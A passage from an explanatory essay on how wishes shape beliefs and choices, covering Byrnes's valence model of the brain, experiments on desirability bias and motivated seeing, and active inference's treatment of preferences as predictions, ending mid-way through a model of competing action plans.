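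The other case is people's accounts of their own motives. Byrnes imagines that he grabs Emma's unattended lollipop because he is hungry and callous. Then he thinks of a kinder explanation: he is taking it because she probably wants him to have it. He has an innate drive to be well regarded, so he expects more reward from the kinder explanation and adopts it over the true one. The only evidence against it is his memory of the event, and the kinder explanation influences how he forms that memory. He could go on deceiving himself for years. Byrnes concludes that rationalising is more like choosing an action than like ordinary wishful thinking, and that it is almost as widespread as choosing actions.

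Unlike a prediction about getting up, an explanation of one's motives doesn't become true because one adopts it. If the woman predicts that she will stay in bed, and stays, her prediction is true. But if she then tells herself that she stayed because her body needed the rest, when she was really avoiding a difficult meeting, her explanation is false. Part of the lollipop story isn't about motives, because whether Emma wants him to have the lollipop is a fact about Emma. He could check it by asking her, but he has little incentive to do so.

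### Valence and the thought generator

In June 2021 Byrnes added corrections to the 2019 essay. He had come to think that reward works through a very different mechanism from the other tests, in different parts of the brain, and that the other tests more or less have a veto. He also rejected more firmly the habit of treating goals as a kind of prior, as when people say that a hungry person has a prior that she will eat soon. (Active inference does treat goals in this way.)

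The veto changes what Byrnes's model predicts about whether she gets out of bed. Under the scoring rule, her record of staying in bed nine mornings in ten would add 2.2 points to staying, which outweighs a bonus of 0.5 for getting up. Under a veto, her record matters only if it rules out getting up, and it doesn't. Habit could still have an influence, because Byrnes thinks that accepted models affect which new ones the brain considers, so the thought of staying may come to her sooner.

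His later essays, parts of which he revised as recently as 2026, develop this further. The central quantity is valence, which *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* describes as roughly how appealing or off-putting a thought feels. When the woman considers getting up, the process runs as follows.

1. Her cortex, which Byrnes calls the thought generator, produces the thought "I am getting up now". A thought in his sense can be a perception, a memory or a plan.
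2. A large set of learned predictors, the thought assessors, respond to it. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts from the thought whether she is about to feel cold, another whether she is about to taste something sweet, and another what valence the thought will turn out to deserve.
3. The hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are mostly innate, receive these predictions along with direct information about her body, such as pain and hunger. They set the actual valence, either by accepting the assessor's guess or by overriding it.
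4. If the valence is positive, the thought grows stronger and the motor commands in it take effect. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought, and the generator produces another, perhaps "five more minutes".
5. What happens next corrects the assessors. If the kitchen turns out to be delightful, the thought of getting up will have a higher valence tomorrow.

The veto now comes from the limits that sensations and everything the woman has learned about the world place on which thoughts the generator can produce. Valence selects only among those thoughts. Byrnes says that he can't think he is looking at a cat on his desk when there is no cat there. He can imagine seeing one, but that is a different thought. The model of the world also learns by predicting sensations and correcting its errors, while the assessors learn from the reactions of the innate circuits. An empty wallet therefore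 changes the model of the world however much its owner wanted cash.

Much of the comparison between plans happens in sequence. Byrnes argues that a thought involves activity across most of the cortex, so the thought of getting up and the thought of staying would need the same neurons in different states. A person therefore has to think of one and then the other, and the second replaces the first if it feels better. He cites brain recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, which indicate that the rats imagine one route and then the other.

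According to Byrnes, even if pleasant thoughts survive, people don't daydream all day because valence rises as they move from daydream to plan to action. He gives the example of eating a slice of cake. At the first bite, the innate circuits react more strongly than the assessors predicted, and the assessors adjust. After that, any thought that involves eating the cake has some positive valence. The valence is weak for an idle thought about cake, stronger for a plan to buy a slice, and strongest as the fork approaches the mouth, because each of these tends to come shortly before the next.

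A reader objected that vividly imagining a cake activates the idea of eating it far more than looking for a cash machine does, though looking for the machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that something in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the assessors will learn to use it. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage so that it no longer commits him to any view of what that something is. His account of why the woman gets out of bed, when she could lie there enjoying the thought of a lovely morning, therefore depends on a signal that nobody has identified.

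The later essays also change the prediction's role. Byrnes distinguishes the idea of standing up, which includes how it would feel and the empty chair afterwards, from the action program, which is the set of outputs that would make the muscles do it. If the program is active and has positive valence, the person stands up. He analyses an intention as the thought that the program is now on one's mind, normally followed at once by the action. Because this is a thought about oneself, it has its own valence, which depends partly on one's reputation and the story one tells about one's life. "I'm getting up, as I promised myself I would" may appeal to the woman even when the cold floor doesn't. Some of that appeal spreads to the action, so her thought about what she is doing can help cause it.

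### How wishes still reach beliefs

In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes describes how desires can still influence people's beliefs under this arrangement. The world-model learns from whatever sensations arrive, but valence controls where a person looks, what she reads and whom she talks to. The woman can't make herself believe that it is six while she is looking at a clock that shows seven, but she can turn over so that she doesn't see the clock.

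The same loophole explains confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. Suppose people would find it unpleasant to doubt some belief, perhaps because their friends all share it. They learn from experience that taking a good counterargument seriously may lead to doubt, so the prospect of reading one becomes unpleasant too, and they do something else instead. They keep the belief because they never see the evidence against it, not because a wish overrules that evidence.

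Valence also affects how hard people search for ideas. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the pleasant thought "and then it's open" in mind, which keeps her looking for ways to open it. Someone who looks for flaws in her own design has to keep "and then it fails" in mind, which makes her want to stop. The woman will find it easier to think of reasons why she could miss the nine o'clock meeting than reasons why she couldn't. Anxious people seem to be an exception. A parent whose child is late home may imagine one disaster after another without wanting any of them. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. In an April 2026 update, he compares the way anxiety draws attention to the reflex that turns people's heads towards a sudden noise.

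Experience corrects some of these errors. Byrnes observes that people seldom deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Motivated reasoning is far more common in politics, where beliefs rarely have such direct consequences for the people who hold them. On this view, wishes distort a belief less when being wrong has quick and painful consequences.

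Valence controls thoughts, but the brain also senses it, and the world-model uses it as data. This can mislead people, as when a general liking for a company makes them doubt that it broke the law. Byrnes argues that it isn't always a mistake, though, since good qualities often do go together. *Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible* develops a similar idea into a rival explanation of wishful thinking. Setting a goal gives people feelings about it, and these feelings are private information that systematically supports conclusions in line with the goal. Two groups with identical priors and opposite goals can then see the same evidence, reason in a fully Bayesian way, and reach opposite conclusions. If that is right, an experiment in which people believe what they want doesn't show that reward has overridden their evidence, because their feelings may have been part of that evidence.

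### Guessing what one wants

Byrnes's account predicts that wishes have a large effect on what people expect of their own actions and only a small effect on what they expect of the world. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments on expectations about the world. They left out events that people could control, because wanting such an event rightly makes people expect it more. A runner who wants to win, for example, will train harder and so has more reason to expect to win. Their review therefore can't test the prediction about people's own actions, although their reason for the exclusion is consistent with it.

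They also left out studies that only found a correlation between wanting an outcome and expecting it. In 1932, for example, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters and 73 per cent of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win the presidency. But people may come to support the candidate they expect to win, or may hear things about a candidate that affect both their support and their forecast. To show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it, an experimenter has to change what people want.

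In the classic method, which dates from 1951, children drew cards from packs after hearing what proportion were picture cards. Drawing a picture gained them a point with some packs and lost them one with others. Before each draw, they told the experimenter whether they really expected a picture. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected one if it would gain them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Students who later played the same game showed a much smaller difference. Across all packs, they expected the marked card 61 per cent of the time when it won points and 48 per cent when it lost them.

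Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such studies (leaving out the children, whose result was extreme) and found that the effect depended on the question.

| Question | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome will happen? (games of chance) | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| How likely is it? (games of chance) | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations | −0.10 to 0.12 |
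| How likely is it? (contests and other realistic events) | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations | 0.08 to 0.31 |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is substantial. If 40 per cent of people predicted a picture card when they didn't want one, about 60 per cent would predict it when they did. Stressing accuracy or paying for it made no significant difference. But when people estimated how likely the card was, their wishes had no detectable effect on average.

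This is what one would expect if being able to express uncertainty keeps people's wishes from affecting their beliefs. If half the cards in a pack are picture cards, someone asked for the chance that the next card is one can answer "50 per cent". If she is asked to predict whether it will be one, she must pick an answer, though nothing she knows favours either. Her guess is an action, and reward can decide it without changing what she believes about the pack. Windschitl and colleagues, in *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010), proposed much the same explanation, which they call biased guessing, and supported it with five experiments. They argue that people are often realistic about likelihoods but tend to guess the outcome they want when a prediction seems arbitrary.

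Comparing packs with different proportions of cards tests this more closely. If reward only broke ties, the odds ratio should be high for evenly divided packs and near 1 for the others. If reward added a fixed bonus, as in the scoring rule, the odds ratio should be about the same for every pack. The ratios were 2.55 when 10% of the cards were of the relevant kind, 2.67 at 30%, 4.26 at 50%, 3.34 at 70% and 3.89 at 90%. The peak at 50% is consistent with tie-breaking, but the differences could be due to chance, and the ratios for uneven packs are well above 1. Those ratios may be high partly because people seldom guess the likelier card every time, and their wishes can influence when they guess the other one.

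The absence of an effect on likelihood judgments is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Krizan and Windschitl note, someone who knows that half the cards are pictures can give that figure without consulting her own expectations. Realistic events offer no such figure, and wishes did have a small effect on judgments about them. Two experiments randomly assigned people to darts teams and asked them to estimate each team's chances in a series of throws. People rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than members of the other team did. In a trivia contest, however, people were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, which wishing for victory doesn't explain.

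In studies published in 2023, experimenters led people to prefer one side in a close basketball game or endurance race, then had them watch most of it. People favoured that side more strongly when asked to predict the winner than when asked who was likelier to win, even when both questions allowed only two answers. So having to pick one option can't be the whole reason for the difference. The researchers suggest that the two questions have different connotations, and being asked for a prediction may encourage people to voice a hunch.

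The six studies in *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (2022) also found that people predicted what they wanted when their uncertainty came partly from not knowing the facts, and not only from chance. Experience may not remove the bias either. Massey and colleagues (2011) reasoned that as people learn more, they should get better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but they will also have more material to justify the prediction they prefer. People can use evidence this way whenever it supports several interpretations, so evidence about the outside world constrains beliefs less than Byrnes's strict tests suggest.

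### Seeing what one wants

A card game tests expectations about future events. Byrnes's veto should be strongest for what a person is currently seeing, so experiments on vision are a harder test. In one, 30 people lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly reported which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet on "more face" or "more scene", and the participant gained 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. Only the actual mixture decided the bet, so participants couldn't win it by giving the answer they hoped for.

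Participants still leaned towards the answer their teammate had bet on. For a picture that a typical participant would otherwise call a scene half the time, the reported effect works out at about 54 per cent "scene" answers when the teammate had bet on a scene and 46 per cent when the teammate had bet on a face. Reading the word "scene" does not seem to explain this, because the answers leaned the opposite way in rounds where an opponent made the bet and the participant gained if it was wrong. More biased participants earned less. A second group of 28 people, tested outside the scanner, gave similar results.

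The experimenters then asked whether the bets had changed what people saw or only what they reported. They fitted a standard model of quick decisions, in which noisy evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches one of two thresholds. A greater readiness to give the wanted answer would move the starting point closer to that answer's threshold, while a change in how people process the picture would make evidence for that answer accumulate faster. A model with both effects fitted best, though a model with only faster accumulation came close.

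The scans pointed to separate mechanisms. Before the picture appeared, the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, was more active on trials where people then gave the answer they wanted, and its activity was related to their starting points. Activity in the visual areas shifted slightly towards the category they wanted to see, and this shift was related to how fast evidence accumulated. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, a review of this research, likewise concludes that motivation biases both perception and action through distinct neural systems.

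The shift in starting point fits Byrnes's later account well, because reward acts through a separate system and biases the answer when the picture is ambiguous. The faster accumulation is harder to reconcile with a strict veto, since reward seems to have affected the evidence itself. His loophole could explain it. Brain areas that direct attention were also more active when people gave the answer they wanted, so people may have looked harder for facial features when they hoped to see a face. But a theory that allows both a veto and a loophole fits a wide range of results, and this experiment can't show how strong either is.

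Another experiment used a drawing that people could see as either a horse or a seal. The experimenters told participants that one kind of animal, such as farm animals, would get them orange juice. After showing the drawing, they said the pairing was actually the other way round and asked participants what they had seen. Participants tended to report the animal that had been desirable when they looked, even though reporting it now led to the outcome they didn't want, which suggests they were honestly describing what they saw. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately used an ambiguous picture to create the balance of evidence that Byrnes thinks observers rarely meet by accident. The results therefore show what reward does when the evidence is balanced, but not how often that happens in daily life.

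### Explaining choices that nobody made

Byrnes makes a bolder claim with the lollipop example, that people adopt flattering accounts of their own motives because nothing can refute them. The best-known evidence that people can be wrong about their reasons is a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Then they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Most of the time people didn't notice, and they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

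The result supports part of Byrnes's account. The participants had little except a fading memory to check their explanations against, and they produced explanations that felt true to them. But the result doesn't show that reward selected those explanations. When an experimenter presents a photograph as the one a participant chose, that is good evidence that the participant chose it, and a participant who infers a likely reason from it is making an ordinary inference from a false premise. "I like her earrings" is also no more flattering than most other reasons. To test whether reward selects the explanation, an experimenter would have to hold the evidence constant and vary how good each explanation makes the person look.

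## Can preferences written as predictions do the same work?

In Byrnes's model, reward helps determine what the woman does, while a separate process learns what the world is like. Some neuroscientists think the brain doesn't need a separate reward, because a goal is itself an expectation. Karl Friston, who developed active inference, wrote with colleagues in 2015 that preferred outcomes are the outcomes an agent expects to bring about through its behaviour. On this view, the woman gets up because she expects to have eaten by eight, and getting up is how that expectation comes true. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning.

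If the proposal works, the system that predicts what will happen in the morning can also choose between getting up and staying in bed. But expecting to eat breakfast could lead someone to eat it in two quite different ways. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that researchers have treated two theories as one, and that only one of them does without desires.

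### Expecting breakfast and preferring it

In the first theory, the agent, which Junker and colleagues call optimistic, predicts that things will go well for it, with a full stomach and a body temperature of about 37°C. When the woman is hungry, her sensations don't match the prediction, and because she can't give the prediction up, she can only remove the error by eating. This takes the idea that reflexes move an arm by fulfilling predicted sensations and extends it to a whole morning of actions.

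Predictions that stand in for preferences have to withstand a lot of contrary evidence. If a person treated her hunger as ordinary evidence about what she does, she would conclude after a few missed breakfasts that she doesn't eat in the morning. But some evidence has to change these predictions immediately. The philosopher Colin Klein gives the example of a person who predicts that she will drink water when she is thirsty, and then learns that the water is contaminated. She has to drop the prediction at once, although going thirsty for a long time must not weaken it. The prediction could include an exception ("unless the water is contaminated"), but a creature would need such a clause for every situation it might meet. Klein thinks it is simpler to suppose that she keeps her other beliefs and stops wanting the water.

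An optimistic agent may also need somebody to supply the right expectations. In a 2009 simulation, Friston and colleagues showed an agent the correct sequence of actions without letting it intervene. Once it had learned to expect that sequence, they let it act, and it made its observations match expectations it had learned from the demonstration rather than worked out for itself.

Optimism doesn't break the woman's tie either. Breakfast in the kitchen and another hour of warmth are both good outcomes, and she could stubbornly predict either. An optimistic agent can rank the two predictions only by their precision, so, as Junker and colleagues point out, it has no basis for choosing between them when they are equally precise.

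In the second theory, which dates from the 2015 paper, the agent forecasts what each available plan would lead to and scores the plan by how well the forecast matches a preference distribution. Separate tables list what the agent expects to observe in each situation, how its actions change the situation, and which observations it prefers. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. If its preference were an ordinary forecast, seeing only blue would correct it.

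### Scoring the plans

The rule for choosing a plan is

P(plan) ∝ E(plan) × exp(−γG(plan)).

The symbol ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for every plan, then scales the results to add up to 1. E is habit, or how probable the plan is before the agent considers where it leads. G is the plan's expected free energy, a score where lower is better. The number γ is decisiveness, which controls how strongly differences in G affect the choice. If γ is 0, the choice depends only on habit, and if γ is very large, the agent nearly always chooses the plan with the lowest G.

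G combines two considerations. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, writes the relation as

−G = expected log preference + expected information gain.

For the first term, suppose the woman's preference distribution gives 0.8 to being fed and 0.2 to being unfed. These probabilities express how good each outcome is for her, not her forecast for the morning. To score a plan, she averages the logarithms of these probabilities, weighting each by how likely the plan makes that outcome.

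The second term is the value of information, which is how much she expects to learn from her observations about things she can't observe directly. To calculate it, she takes her uncertainty about what she will observe and subtracts the ambiguity, which is the uncertainty that would remain if she already knew the true state of affairs. Staring at a detuned television has no value of this kind, because the next flicker would be just as unpredictable to someone who knew everything about the room. Opening the curtains to see whether it has snowed does have value, because all her uncertainty about the view comes from not knowing about the snow.

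The same quantity can be rearranged as risk plus ambiguity, where risk is the gap between a plan's likely outcomes and the preferred ones. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) separates out a further term, novelty, for what the agent would learn about how its world works by following the plan.

Now suppose that getting up leads to food with probability 0.9 and staying in bed with probability 0.1, perhaps because her flatmate occasionally brings toast. Both plans would tell her equally much, so the information terms cancel. The expected log preferences are

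getting up: 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.36

staying: 0.1 × ln 0.8 + 0.9 × ln 0.2 ≈ −1.47.

G is therefore about 1.11 lower for getting up. If she has no habit either way and γ is 1, the odds on getting up are exp(1.11), or about 3 to 1. The table also shows what happens if she is more decisive, if habit favours staying by nine to one, and if she doesn't care whether she eats.

| Habit | γ | Chance of getting up if she prefers 0.8 fed | Chance of getting up if she prefers 0.5 fed |
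|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Even | 4 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 9 to 1 for staying | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 9 to 1 for staying | 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, the preference for food breaks the tie. Without it, her chance of getting up stays at one half, however decisive she is, because γ can only magnify an existing difference. Habit can also break a tie, but it would keep her in bed whether or not there was breakfast. She needs a γ of about 2 to overcome a nine-to-one habit.

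The chance to learn something can also make her more likely to get up. Suppose there is an even chance that it snowed in the night, and she can find out only by getting up. Removing that uncertainty is worth ln 2, or about 0.69. With even habits and γ at 1, this raises her chance of getting up from 0.75 to 0.86. If she had no interest in breakfast, she would still get up two times out of three to find out whether it had snowed. A short-sighted reward-seeker, like the one who never tried early mornings, puts no value on finding out.

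How much an agent cares about information is a separate matter from how decisive it is. *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks* (2026), which models agents that move towards light, has one setting for each. The first changes the values of the actions, and the second changes only how sharply the agent chooses between them. (Kouw also uses the letter γ, but for the weight on information.)

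In active inference, the probabilities that the rule produces are the woman's beliefs about what she will do. If she picks a plan at random with those probabilities, her response function is f(p) = p. Any belief would then have been accurate, as when she estimated her chance of getting up from her own record. If she instead takes the most probable action, as the agents of Kouw and of Nuijten and colleagues do, she gets up whenever her belief that she will is above one half. Either way, accuracy could not have singled out 0.75, which came from the preferences, the forecasts and γ.

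### Keeping hopes out of the forecasts

Writing goals as probabilities makes them easy to confuse with forecasts. Nuijten and colleagues describe a known fault of this kind, called optimistic inference. A planner can suppose it has reached its goal and infer which actions must have led there, but the same inference also revises its beliefs about events it doesn't control.

The woman predicts a 0.1 chance of being fed if she stays in bed. Multiplying this forecast by her preferences gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for being fed and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for being unfed. Scaled to add up to 1, these give being fed a probability of 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Her estimate of the chance that someone will bring her toast has roughly tripled because she would like some. This is the same mistake as imagining money in an empty wallet, and here it follows directly from the formula.

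The remedies keep the two kinds of probability separate. Nuijten and colleagues tested a correction, published in 2024, that stops the planner from computing plans as if it could influence chance events. Kouw holds the agent's forecasts fixed during planning, so only its beliefs about its own actions can change. Under Kouw's method, wanting toast can make the woman more confident that she will get up, but the chance of toast in bed stays at 0.1. Byrnes proposed a similar separation for the brain.

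Information-seeking has also needed separate treatment. Friston's original free energy, which active inference uses for perception, measures how badly a set of beliefs fits the evidence already received. Kouw shows that if an agent plans by applying this quantity unchanged to the future, the information term cancels out exactly, and the agent pursues its preferences with no curiosity. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), however, finds that an agent that reduces the gap between its expected and preferred futures can be expected to gain more information, though this is not guaranteed.

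Both 2026 papers therefore add something. Kouw requires the agent to expect a minimum amount of information, which increases as its preferences get vaguer. If the resulting weight on information is 1, the agent follows the standard rule exactly, and if it is 0, the agent has no curiosity. Nuijten and colleagues add terms they call epistemic priors to the agent's model, and show that ordinary free energy then yields the expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

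They tested the addition in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of the two arms. A cue off the direct route showed which arm held the reward. Over 200 runs, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and found the reward. Two agents without them never visited the cue and found the reward in 48 and 52 per cent of runs, about as often as by guessing. In Kouw's version of the maze, an agent that put no value on future information reached the reward in 82 per cent of runs, while agents using the standard rule or Kouw's variant reached it in every run.

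The benefit of epistemic priors depends on the task. When Nuijten and colleagues had agents find a key and unlock a door, the agent with epistemic priors succeeded 89 per cent of the time, as did an agent with only the correction for chance events. An agent with neither succeeded 4 per cent of the time. The agents saw the key and the door as they moved around, so they did not need to search for information.

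Another of their mazes showed a weakness in scoring fixed plans. Moves there could go wrong at random, so an agent did best if it adapted to wherever it ended up. The standard method scores each complete sequence of actions separately, so it underrates a first step that is useful because the agent can respond to what happens next. An agent using this method visited the cue in 66 per cent of runs and succeeded in 61 per cent, against 100 per cent for the version that allowed for its own later reactions. The woman would make the same mistake if she compared "get up and go running" with "get up and go back to bed" without considering getting up, looking at the weather and then deciding.

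### The dark room

A creature that only wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would contradict its predictions. Real animals leave such rooms to eat, explore and play. Critics conclude that animals must have some motive besides avoiding surprise.

According to *The Problems with Prediction*, the usual reply is that surprise depends on what the creature expects. Hunger and thirst are sensations too, and an animal whose body leads it to expect food will find the room more and more surprising as the hours pass. The plan-scoring rule gives the same answer. If the woman were certain to go unfed in the dark room, the expected log preference of staying there would be ln 0.2, or −1.61, which is worse than for either of her other plans. She would also learn nothing there.

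This answers the simplest form of the objection, but it replaces a general wish to avoid surprise with a specific expectation of food. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asked whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unfamiliar. A defender can answer that she has a deeper expectation of being able to feed herself, which outweighs her experience of poverty. She may have one, but if we can attribute to her whatever expectation fits her behaviour, no behaviour could count against the theory.

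This worry applies most strongly to the free energy principle, the much broader claim that anything which keeps itself in existence will behave as if it were minimising surprise. Friston accepted in 2012 that the principle is true by definition, writing that "the tautology here is deliberate" and comparing it to adaptive fitness. The principle applies equally to the woman who gets up and the flatmate who sleeps until noon, so it can't explain the difference between them. However, a particular preference distribution can be wrong. If a researcher estimates the figures 0.8 and 0.2 from one month of mornings, data from the next month may refute them.

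### Desire under another name

Yon, Heyes and Press object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) that describing the mind only in terms of predictions leaves desire unexplained. They were responding to claims such as "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On that view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry later.

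Their main argument is that a single state can't do both jobs at once. A person reaching for a mug has to register that her hand is still by her side and also aim to have it on the mug. If one prediction represents both positions, it can drive the hand only while the brain discounts the evidence of where the hand is. But people track their hands while reaching and correct the movement if something unexpected disturbs it.

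Yon and colleagues also describe cases in which what people want doesn't match what they expect. Some people with addictions expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel driven to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. These conditions are hard to describe without distinguishing what a person thinks will happen from what moves her to act.

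These objections are strongest against the optimistic agent. Ryan Smith and colleagues replied in 2022 that the newer models do contain desires, because some of their mathematical terms have the role that desires have in everyday explanations. Junker and colleagues agree that the preference table has that role. It guides the choice of plan, the agent tries to change the world to match it, and evidence about the world need not alter it. They blame part of the confusion on the word "belief", which in this literature means any probability distribution. A 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describes a preference as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues think this misrepresents how the kind of model in the textbook works.

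Yon and colleagues had anticipated this solution. They noted that models which plan over time contain separate predictions about the world and about possible actions. They said they would welcome a step towards calling these beliefs and desires, provided that the theory's defenders stopped claiming to explain the mind with a single kind of state.

The reply works well for the hand and the mug, since the agent can forecast one thing and prefer another. Addiction is harder, because a preference for the drug would explain why someone takes it but not why she expects no reward from it. Habit is one possible explanation, since in the example a strong habit kept the woman in bed even though her preferences favoured breakfast. But a felt compulsion seems to involve more than a high value of E.

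### One algorithm or two

Byrnes mainly objects that the vocabulary isn't useful. He imagines a lizard that moves to warm places when it is cold and to cool places when it is hot, and whose brain does this by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever leads to reward. Byrnes thinks it adds confusion and no insight to say that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction true.

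*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers that nobody should assume what a lizard's brain is doing, and that scientists have to test which algorithm better predicts its behaviour. It also argues that active inference is the more general theory, and that a form of reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent's observations are unambiguous. Like Friston, it says bluntly that "Goals are just beliefs about the future."

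Generality is a weak reason to prefer a theory of one particular brain, because a broader framework may fit the lizard only by including the correct, narrower theory. But the reply is correct that Byrnes built his conclusion into the example, since a lizard that learns by reward is easier to describe as learning by reward.

Byrnes has a better argument, about how a brain could learn. If the woman predicts a warm kitchen and finds a cold one, she learns what she should have predicted. But if she stays in bed and has a bad morning, she doesn't learn what she should have done, because she never sees how the morning would have gone if she had got up. Byrnes concludes that a brain needs at least partly different algorithms for correcting its predictions and for improving its actions, even if one equation covers both.

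The reply concedes that systems almost always implement perception and action separately, but argues for studying them together because perception exists to guide action and each constantly affects the other. That is reasonable advice, but Byrnes could accept it and keep his conclusion. The reply also concedes that the free energy principle inspired active inference but doesn't imply it, and doesn't explain where an agent's goals come from.

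### What the two sides still disagree about

The dispute over optimistic agents is about mechanism, because an optimistic woman and one who scores plans would make different forecasts. If both had decided to stay in bed and were offered an even bet on whether they would be fed, the optimist would bet that she would be, while the plan-scorer would bet against it because she remembers that staying in bed leads to food only one time in ten.

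For plan-scoring agents, much of the dispute is about wording. Nuijten and colleagues note that one can read a preference distribution as a reward in exponential form, so taking its logarithm recovers the reward. Preferences of 0.8 for fed and 0.2 for unfed make being fed worth ln 4, or 1.39, more than being unfed. Getting up raises the chance of food by 0.8, so its advantage is 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11. A reward-seeking agent that applied the same formula to these values would also get up with probability 0.75. Such an agent can be curious too. The light-seeking agents have ordinary rewards, which the paper describes as analogous, but not identical, to expected log preferences, and they get a bonus for information.

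The match isn't perfect, because an agent following the rule aims for a distribution of outcomes, while a reward-seeker aims for the best outcome. Suppose the flatmate is certain to bring breakfast as promised, while getting up leads to food only nine times in ten. Waiting has an expected log preference of ln 0.8, or −0.22, which is better than the −0.36 for getting up. But if she gets up, she learns something by seeing whether she gets food, and the formula adds 0.33 for this. Getting up then scores −0.04, so the rule slightly favours the less reliable breakfast. A woman who cared only about eating would wait for the flatmate. This difference disappears if the preferences are extreme enough, as in Kouw's experiments, where the rewarding outcome gets a probability of 0.998. With moderate preferences, though, an experimenter could in principle tell the two agents apart.

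They also differ over where the figure of 0.8 comes from. In a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and colleagues, an agent learns its preferences in the same way as its forecasts, by counting what it observes. Junker and colleagues imagine this agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random at first and happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. It then begins to favour spaghetti, concludes that it is the kind of agent that enjoys it, and ends up eating it every night, regardless of how it tastes. In the model's own simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal came to prefer the obstacles.

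The woman would do no better if she learned her preferences from what usually happens to her. If she stays in bed nine mornings in ten, she gets fed on about 18 per cent of mornings. Preferences copied from that record would be 0.18 for fed and 0.82 for unfed, and at γ = 1 with even habits her chance of getting up would fall from 0.75 to 0.23. To learn that breakfast is worth getting up for, she needs a signal that depends on how eating affects her, such as relief from hunger, and that signal would function as a reward.

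## How does one plan win when none is better?

A reward signal can break a tie between plans only if their expected rewards differ. Suppose the woman has got up and wants coffee, and two identical cups are on the counter, equally close to her hand. She sees nothing that favours either cup, and the coffee will taste the same from both. If she expects to take the left one, she will take it, and the same is true of the right one. Yet people in this position take a cup within a second or so.

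In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking". People pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, whereas choosing means deciding for reasons. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans picks one. Ullmann-Margalit thought such cases were very common, especially in commercial societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

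Someone who picks has a reason to take a cup, since she wants coffee, but no reason to take this one rather than the other. The cups are a cleaner case than the bed because she gets neither cup if she fails to settle on one. If she fails to settle between getting up and staying in bed, she stays in bed.

### Plans that suppress one another

In *Cortical mechanisms of action selection*, Cisek (2007) proposed the affordance competition hypothesis, named for affordances, the actions that the surroundings make possible. According to this hypothesis, the brain prepares several of the available movements at the same time, and the neural activity behind each one competes with the rest. *Repetition effects in action planning reflect effector- but not hemisphere-specific coding* explains that, under this hypothesis, once the activity for one movement reaches a threshold, it grows further and inhibits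 the activity for the others. The hypothesis differs from a common view in which the brain first builds a picture of the world, then decides what to do, and only then works out the movement.

Two equations show how this could work. Let L and R be the activity of the neurons preparing reaches to the left and right cups, respectively.

change in L = I_L − kL − wR + noise

change in R = I_R − kR − wL + noise

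Here *I* is the input that supports each plan, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and *w* is how strongly each plan inhibits the other. Activity can't fall below zero. For example, let *k* = 1, *w* = 2 and both inputs = 1, with time in tenths of a second.

A plan without a rival would settle at 1, where the leak cancels the input. Two equal plans hold each other down to one third, since 1 − 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. If a movement starts when its plan reaches 0.8, neither cup gets taken while the plans stay balanced. But the balance is unstable. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

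change in (L − R) = (I_L − I_R) + (w − k)(L − R) + noise.

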